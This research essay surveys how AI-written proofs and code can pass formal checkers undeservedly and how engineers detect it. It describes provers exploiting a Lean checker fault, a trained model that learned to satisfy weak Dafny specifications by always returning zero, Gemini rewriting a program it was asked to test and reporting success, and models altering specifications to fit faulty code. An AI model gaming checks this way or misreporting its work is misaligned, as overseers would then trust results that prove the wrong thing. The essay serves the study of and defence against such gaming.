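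GasStationManager suggested planting "canaries", theorems known to be false, in the training data. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker must be faulty. But if developers discard every model caught this way, they may select for models that avoid canaries and exploit the fault elsewhere. Rute added that a language model might not try to prove something blatantly false, though it might try a less obvious falsehood.

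Rute was more optimistic about checkers. In the same thread he argued that the trusted code could be small and heavily inspected, and that good shared standards would mostly end these problems, except for something as ingenious as a true kernel bug. He thought DeepSeek's team had trusted Lean's front end too much. His optimism was reasonable in May 2025, and he was right about the DeepSeek fault, which a simple check of each proof's axioms would have caught. But AI searches found several true kernel bugs in a few weeks in 2026, so they no longer look like such a remote exception.

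GasStationManager also tested whether a language model could spot the gap without using Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read the flawed miniF2F proof, and both identified the bad step. But they also declared a valid proof from the same prover invalid, so they were not much use for deciding which proofs to accept.

Ulusan and colleagues tested this ability more systematically with 250 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation 59.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover did so 9.4 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a model can evidently be good at getting proofs accepted and very bad at judging them.

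### An audit of every accepted proof

The DeepSeek fault was still producing false successes in August 2026, more than a year after people had noticed it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran three provers on four benchmarks and audited every proof that Lean's ordinary check had accepted. They recompiled each proof with an added command that lists the theorem's axioms, and rejected it if it depended on the axiom that Lean uses to mark a missing proof.

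They compared two ways of using a fixed model. In plain sampling, the prover makes a set number of independent attempts at each problem. In tree search, the program divides a problem into subgoals and uses Lean's verdicts, along with scores from a language model, to decide where to spend further attempts. Neither method retrains the prover, but both select for acceptance. These are the results for DeepSeek's small model on the 659 problems in the current PutnamBench:

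| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts produced one more genuine solution and four more false ones. One would expect this if the model had nearly run out of problems it could solve without the exploit but could still find new places to use it. The numbers are small, though, and each row comes from a single run.

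Tree search produced more than twice as many false solutions as sampling with the same number of attempts. It also produced many more genuine ones, so the false share was similar, at 41 to 43 percent for tree search and 31 to 44 percent for sampling. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false solutions to the search method. A better search seems to find more of both the genuine and the false solutions that the checker accepts.

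The other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina, produced no such proofs on any benchmark. Even DeepSeek's model never used the exploit successfully on the two sets of physics problems, probably because it could not write the surrounding proof well enough. A prover can therefore exploit a fault in a checker only if it comes across the fault and is good enough at the subject to make the rest of the proof compile.

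The audit took little effort and removed every proof with this kind of gap, which supports Rute's view of checker errors. It was not designed to find kernel bugs or wrong statements. If one of the 25 remaining solutions proved a misformalized problem, its list of axioms would look normal.

### Programs that meet a weak specification

Experiments with code-writing models test more directly what training does to weak specifications. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Tan's thesis supervisor, Max Tegmark, is a proponent of guaranteed-safe AI. The tasks came from a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. The model wrote eight programs for each task, and training rewarded those that the verifier accepted, with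 partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification.

The results looked like a great success at first. The average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over a run that made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks, logged throughout the run. The answers had quickly become short and then hardly changed.

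In one task, about packing objects, the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program returned zero every time, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the required answer, and the model's program called it. Tan calls both behaviours specification hacking, but only the first would be a problem for a safety gate, because the packing program is wrong for almost every input and still has a valid proof. The farm program gives the right answer, even though the model learned nothing about writing programs.

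If weak specifications had been as hard to exploit as the one-in-a-million fault in the example above, 200,000 attempts would have had an 18 percent chance of finding one. Tan's small model found them early and then used them repeatedly. The verifier and the training method both worked correctly, but the model learned to satisfy a bad specification.

Five logged tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from hacking, but Tan's next experiment gives some indication. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for how faithful their specifications were, how much of the answer they gave away and how difficult the tasks were. Only 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 from the original source. Training on the filtered tasks raised the reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end.

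The large drop from 0.581 is consistent with much of the earlier reward being undeserved, but the new tasks were also harder and used a different answer format. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, solving 5.4 percent of held-out tasks before training and 31.1 percent at the end. Training could therefore produce real improvement on cleaner specifications.

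Weak specifications also get into training data when AI systems help produce the tasks. *ExVerus* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing proofs about Rust programs, found that many tasks in a synthetic dataset had conditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. A language model judged each task five times, and filtering by majority vote left 67 tasks. In Tan's experiment, the specifications were fixed and the model learned to exploit them. If a training process also rewards a model for writing specifications that are easy to satisfy, it will create new gaps in the specifications as well as find existing ones.

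### Stopping the prover from changing the question

A model can also get an undeserved acceptance by altering the specification. A LessWrong post on the pitfalls of formal proof describes a simple example, in which an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked for a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

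Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed their training to make such tricks unprofitable. An audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. A second check looks for commands that tell the verifier to assume something it was supposed to prove. The scoring puts any honest attempt above any dishonest one:

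| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The partial score depends on how many of the verifier's requirements a program meets. Ma and colleagues fix the list of requirements before the model starts, because otherwise the model could raise its score by giving itself easier things to prove.

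Training under these rules raised the largest model's success rate at writing new verified code from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs. On SWE-Proof, which has formal specifications based on real bug reports in Python projects, the rate rose from 56.3 to 100 percent. Optimization pressure can therefore produce real proofs instead of this kind of cheating when training holds the question fixed and punishes attempts to change it.

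The audit can only compare a specification with the original, though, so a specification that was weak from the start passes easily. Tan's quality filter rejected 149 of 443 DafnyBench tasks, some perhaps only because they were too easy. Some of the verified programs may well do less than their users would want, but the filter's rejection rate does not show that a third of the specifications behind the 93.5 percent were poor, because the two projects selected their tasks differently.

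In another experiment, Ma and colleagues compared proofs with practical results. For each bug report, the model wrote a small verified program that captured the required behaviour and a patch for the real software. Hidden tests then checked the patch. When a second model helped finish the proofs, training raised the share of complete proofs from 76.1 to 88.1 percent and the share of successful patches from 59.6 to 72.5 percent. Without the second model, proofs improved from 84.4 to 89.9 percent and patches from 62.4 to 68.8 percent, but the trend for patches was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

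Even after training, the model proved its small program correct considerably more often than it fixed the actual bug. The proof was about the small program and the tests were about the patch, so this gap is closer to the problem of a false world model, where the proof describes one thing and safety depends on another. The gap does not directly measure weak specifications. It remained even though the training reward included the patch's test results. A safety gate may have no such second signal, because we cannot let cars hit pedestrians to find out what the specification left out.

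Once a developer has blocked altered specifications and hidden assumptions, a prover can get undeserved rewards only through faults deeper in the checker or gaps in the original specification. A weak prover will probably find the gaps first, since satisfying a bad specification takes little skill. A much stronger prover could find both, and a kernel fault would be more useful to it because it works on every theorem. None of the trained models in these experiments attacked a kernel, but they were small by current standards.

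### The bet on Lean

Max and Thomas, the formal-methods specialists, both expect AI systems to cheat. They have a $256 bet on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof will pass Comparator and survive 48 hours of expert attention.

Max's main reason is that AI companies have a strong financial incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can check the answers, and that reinforcement learning, in Max's view, consistently produces models that cheat. Max thinks it would be silly to expect Lean to be an exception. Models may already have cheated this way, since Max is unsure whether OpenAI found all of its Lean kernel bugs by looking for them or whether some turned up while a model was gaming its reward.

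Thomas, who writes Lean extensions professionally, is counting on human investigators to catch cheating. Lean lets them inspect a proof at every stage, from the source text to the exported data, and cheating tends to need distinctive commands that experts know to look for. But Thomas worries about a small exploit inside a huge proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines of code. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this worry is realistic.

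Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would win Max the bet, so the outcome alone will not show which kind of error is more dangerous. Thomas's reasons mostly concern bugs, and Lean gained several more kernels in October, so a wrong statement looks like Max's better chance. Somebody would also have to find the flaw before the year ends, or Thomas would win.

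## Can specifications be tested and repaired as checkers are?

If a checker accepts a proof of False, it has a bug, whatever its users wanted from it. Anyone can confirm this by running the checker on the proof file.

A weak specification produces no contradiction, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the formal statement with what people wanted, which nobody has written in formal language. Lahiri (2024), of Microsoft Research, concludes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, apply the point to AI systems that write verified code, which can check each proof definitively with a theorem prover but have no such check for the specification. Repairing one specification also rarely helps with the next, whereas repairing the kernel protects every later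 proof.

Engineers have several ways to narrow this difference, most of which replace the question "is this what we meant?" with a smaller one that a computer can answer.

### Theorems about nothing

A computer can expose contradictory assumptions in a specification as conclusively as it can expose a kernel bug. A vacuity check tries to derive False from the specification's assumptions. If it succeeds, any proof that relies on those assumptions is vacuous.

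Suppose an engineer wants to sort only non-empty lists without repeated numbers, and writes this assumption about the input $x$:

$$|x| > 0 \ \wedge\ \forall i,j.\ x_i \neq x_j$$

The engineer forgot to add that $i$ and $j$ must differ. Taking $i=j$ gives $x_i \neq x_i$, so no list meets the assumption, and any program counts as a correct sorting program. A vacuity check finds this immediately. But if the engineer had also left out $|x|>0$, the empty list would meet the assumption, because it has no elements to compare. The check would then find nothing, even though the theorem covers only that list.

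A better check also requires the assumptions to allow particular inputs, such as [3, 1, 2]. Nair and colleagues built a specification that scored perfectly on tests of outputs, accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one, even though its assumptions excluded every input the program was supposed to handle.

Hardware engineers have known about the problem for decades. Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. For example, "every request eventually receives a grant" is true of a chip that never sends a request. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes, however, that engineers in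 other studies did not consider every vacuity a problem. The 20 percent figure is therefore best read as one laboratory's experience with first drafts, not as the error rate of finished specifications.

Vacuity checks are now a routine feature of some tools. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes options that warn about rules whose assumptions exclude every case, assertions that are always true, and unnecessary assumptions. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* extends the idea to specifications for systems that do not exist yet. If someone can simplify a specification without changing its meaning, every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. This check would suit a safety gate, because the gate's owner should finish the specification before any prover starts work on it.

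### Testing a sorting specification

A specification that leaves out pedestrians covers many cases, so it is not vacuous, but it requires too little in each case. To find this kind of gap, an engineer can list facts that a good specification should imply and have a prover try to derive them from the specification without using the program. For example, a sorting specification should imply that [2, 1] becomes [1, 2] and that [2, 1, 1] becomes [1, 1, 2].

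| Requirement on the output | Implies the result for [2, 1]? | Implies the result for [2, 1, 1]? | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | No | No | Always returns the empty list |
| In order, same length, no number added or lost | Yes | No | Turns [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2] |
| In order, a permutation of the input | Yes | Yes | None |

The requirement in the middle row looks thorough and passes the first test. Only a test with a repeated number reveals its flaw. The method's main weakness is that an engineer who forgot about repeated numbers when writing the specification could easily forget them again when choosing the tests. A failed derivation can also be ambiguous, because the prover may have stopped before finding a proof that exists.

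Another method alters the program instead. A tool makes many small changes to a program that meets its specification and runs the verifier on each altered version, or mutant. If a mutant still passes, either the change made no difference or the specification doesn't cover the behaviour that changed. For example, the sorting program that returns an empty list passes until the specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

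Some surviving mutants are harmless. Insertion sort places each new item by moving larger items out of the way. If a mutant also moves equal items, a list of numbers comes out the same. But the mutant reverses the original order of records with equal keys, so its survival shows that the specification does not require that order to be kept. Whether the specification should require it depends on what the user wants.

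In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs, producing 118,458 mutants. They examined 284 of the mutants that still passed verification by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Their opening example is a program that should return the elements two arrays have in common. The specification required everything in the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every common element to be in the result. A mutant with one block deleted therefore passed even though it always returned an empty list. The method works, but it is slow because someone has to read the surviving mutants.

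### A certificate of weakness

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) automated most of that reading. The tool runs the original program and each surviving mutant on the same inputs until it finds an input on which their outputs differ. That input and the mutant, which provably meets the specification, form a certificate of weakness. Anyone can recheck the certificate with Dafny and a small validator, without trusting the tool that produced it.

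This is probably the closest thing to a proof of False for specifications. It shows that the specification allows more than one output for the same input. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and they can certify this too. They use Dafny to prove that two calls to the same program with the same input return equal outputs. The proof can use only what the specification guarantees about each call, so if it succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each permitted input.

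One of their test problems asks how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The specification, which the benchmark had labelled strong, required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returned 462 and a mutant returned 0.

Silva and colleagues examined 359 specifications that a language model had written and labelled "strong", and certified 252 of them (70 percent) as weak. In another collection, the published counts imply that only about 10 percent of the specifications that humans had labelled "strong" were weak. Certifying 3,910 programs took 58 hours of computing, or less than a minute each on average, and the tool settled 91 percent of them without help.

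A certificate does not show that a specification matches what people intended. In one case, the specification allowed exactly one output, and that output was wrong for the task. Many good specifications also allow several outputs. Safety specifications nearly always do. For example, a car may brake, turn or hold its speed as long as it hits nothing. Showing that such a specification allows two different actions does not show that it is flawed. A critic has to show that it allows a harmful action, and Dafny has no way to check whether an action is harmful.

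Mutants may also differ from the mistakes engineers make. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review chip designs, found that testing with artificial mutants hid the systems' failures to spot bugs, and recommends using real defects where possible. A specification that rejects every mutant may still allow an error that no mutation tool would create.

### Second specifications and plain-language translations

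If two people write specifications $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the same task, a computer can look for an input $x$ and output $y$ that one accepts and the other rejects:

$$S_1(x,y) \wedge \neg S_2(x,y) \quad\text{or}\quad S_2(x,y) \wedge \neg S_1(x,y)$$

Any such pair proves that the two specifications differ, and people can often tell which is right by looking at the pair. Nair and colleagues found one in CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code generation. Its official specification for the area of a triangle had a condition in the wrong place, so it required nothing unless the base was zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had written a specification that correctly required 3.

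Their automated comparison missed this because it searched for a proof that the two specifications were equivalent, and when it found none, the result was inconclusive. It was also inconclusive for two equivalent descriptions of addition, one requiring the answer to equal $x+y$ and the other requiring the answer minus $x$ minus $y$ to be zero. Searching for a disagreement would have been more informative here, since one case where the specifications differ is enough to show that they aren't equivalent. But if both specifications have the same gap, this search won't find it.

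A method that takes less work is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. *New open tool*, a newsletter post, describes claimcheck, in which a language model translates a formal lemma into English without access to the original requirement. The tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags any mismatch. Hiding the requirement is sensible because a model given it might repeat it instead of translating what the lemma says. People who know no formal language can read the output.

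However, translation loses detail. The automated judge that overrated Herald's Lean statements used this method. A phrase such as "the output is a permutation of the input" sounds right even if the formal definition of "permutation" is wrong. And if the original requirement omitted pedestrians, a perfect translation will match it and won't reveal the omission.

### How well AI systems write specifications

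The simplest way to score an AI system's specifications is to count how many a verifier accepts, but this rewards empty specifications. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications for Java programs that had passed a verifier, nearly all of them written by language models. Of these, 22.7 percent placed no requirement on the program's result. In another 5.6 percent, the model had changed the program.

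Misu and colleagues then tested the specifications on known inputs, with both right and wrong outputs. Only 35.6 percent accepted most of the right results and rejected most of the wrong ones. One specification, for a program that switches letters between upper and lower case, had two faults that a verifier does not report. It was too weak, because it did not define which capital letter should replace a given small one, and too strict, because it excluded harmless inputs such as a plus sign.

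These figures come mostly from models that are now well behind the best. More usefully, the tests helped AI systems write better specifications. Misu and colleagues gave the scores to three coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, as they wrote. All three then produced adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. The scoring matched human judgments of adequacy in only 67 of 100 cases.

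An AI system may also have to write a specification for a program that already contains a mistake. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models written requirements, each with a C program, for 500 correct programs and 903 faulty ones. They didn't tell the models which programs were correct. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but each model produced a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

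Most of the other attempts failed safely, because the faulty program did not pass. The dangerous cases were the faulty programs that did:

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |

The last column depends on the share of programs that were faulty, which was almost two thirds here. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Still, more than half of the programs that passed GPT-5.4-mini's specifications in this experiment were faulty.

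In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes, the model had read the faulty program and written its mistake into the specification, rather than writing a specification that was too vague. Feedback from the verifier and further attempts helped the models overall, but GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications for faulty programs peaked after one round of repair and then fell. When verification fails because the program is wrong, a model can make it pass by changing the specification to match the program.

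One obvious precaution is to hide the program from whoever writes the specification. But when the models saw only the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs, just 9 percent of their specifications for correct programs passed verification, compared with 23 percent when they saw only the code. Verifiers often need hints about how a program works. It would be sensible to settle the requirements on the result first, without the code, and add the hints afterwards. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, but it did not help reliably until they added rounds of repair.

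*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model must rely on its own specification when it writes the program and the proof, so an early mistake can change the goal of the later steps. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when such a sequence of steps fails, it is often unclear which step was at fault. A success can be just as hard to interpret, because the model may have written a specification that is easy to satisfy.

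The tests themselves can give misleading results. Nair and colleagues recorded 469 failures in one set of behavioural tests of AI-written specifications, but 357 of those were errors in the testing software. Counting every failure against the model would have made it look much worse than it was.

### Can people just judge the question?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes the optimistic case. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to check, but the theorem itself fits on one line. If a program checks the proof, a person has to check only that line. Miranda argues that this takes far less work, and that it matters more as AI systems produce arguments that experts cannot follow, but accepts that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

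AI could make the remaining work easier. It can write the mutants, the second specification and the translation, run all the comparisons, and give a person a short list of concrete questions, such as "should [2, 1, 1] become [1, 2, 2]?" People are much better at answering such questions than at spotting a missing clause in a formula. This seems likely to work well for ordinary software functions, and DafnyCert already does part of it at little cost.

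It works less well when the statement relies on long definitions, as Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups does. Tan mentions that a team of expert mathematicians spent a month translating one statement into Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result in advanced mathematics. Specifications of physical safety will also often be long, since they must include a world model.

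A deeper objection is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may overlook the same things, having learned from much the same text. The chance that a hazard gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{author misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{author missed})$$

Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of hazards get past both. If the reviewer misses half of what the author missed, 5 percent do, and another reviewer of the same kind may add very little. None of the benchmarks above measures how often a reviewer misses the hazards that a specification's author missed, although the case for AI review depends heavily on it.

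Using a different model as the reviewer should help, and *RTLReviewBench* recommends combining different models over asking one model repeatedly. But a different model also has its own biases, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributes 9.4 percent of the false alarms in cross-model reviews to them. Most of that 9.4 percent were claims that a tool or feature did not exist, probably because the two models had learned from different data.

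*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often wrongly rejected correct programs at higher rates than they wrongly accepted faulty ones, though the balance varied by model. For a safety gate, false rejection is the better mistake, up to a point. *RTLReviewBench* describes it as the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable, and people who get used to ignoring false alarms will ignore some real ones.

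A model trained under optimization pressure could review a specification with less dependence on the author's assumptions. Before a specification goes into use, developers could reward a model for finding the easiest or strangest behaviour that the specification allows, deliberately repeating what happened by accident in Tan's experiment. This would not require anyone to tell the model what the author forgot, but people would still have to examine what it found and recognize the harm.

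### From programs to cars

Checks on the logic of a specification work the same way for physical systems as for software. A computer can look for contradictory assumptions about roads as easily as about lists. Comparing two specifications written by different people also works, because a traffic engineer and an emergency doctor might forget different hazards.

Data can expose an error in a world model almost as clearly as a proof of False exposes one in a checker. One reliable measurement of worn brakes would refute the model in the toy example, and correcting the model would help every specification that uses it. But data cannot confirm a model as decisively as one measurement can refute it. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that an assumption fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would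 take four months to collect them, and the result would apply only to similar conditions. Conservative bounds reduce how often the assumption fails, but not the amount of driving needed to demonstrate a given rate.

Accident records can serve as tests of expected consequences. A driving specification that accepts the events of a recorded collision is too weak. The specification that covered only the car ahead would fail this test on the first record involving a pedestrian. Engineers can also run one accident record against every driving specification in use, which partly makes up for each repair being local.

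Mutation can reveal gaps in a specification without putting anyone in danger. An engineer can delete the code that brakes for pedestrians and run the verifier again. If the altered controller still passes, the specification does not protect pedestrians. Fonseca and colleagues did much the same to IronFleet when they removed its handling of repeated requests. The method works only if the program does something important that the specification does not require. Human programmers often include such behavior, but an AI controller trained only to satisfy the specification might never have learned to brake for pedestrians, so an engineer could not find the gap by deleting that behavior.

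None of these methods helps much with a hazard that nobody has recorded and nobody can safely stage, such as the release of a new virus or the collapse of a national power grid. Simulation is the usual substitute, but a simulator contains only the hazards its developers included. If they forgot black ice, the simulated car will never skid on it. Engineers can learn something from near misses and from small experiments on parts of the system, such as a single substation, but they then have to assume that the whole system behaves like the part, and no proof checker can test that assumption.
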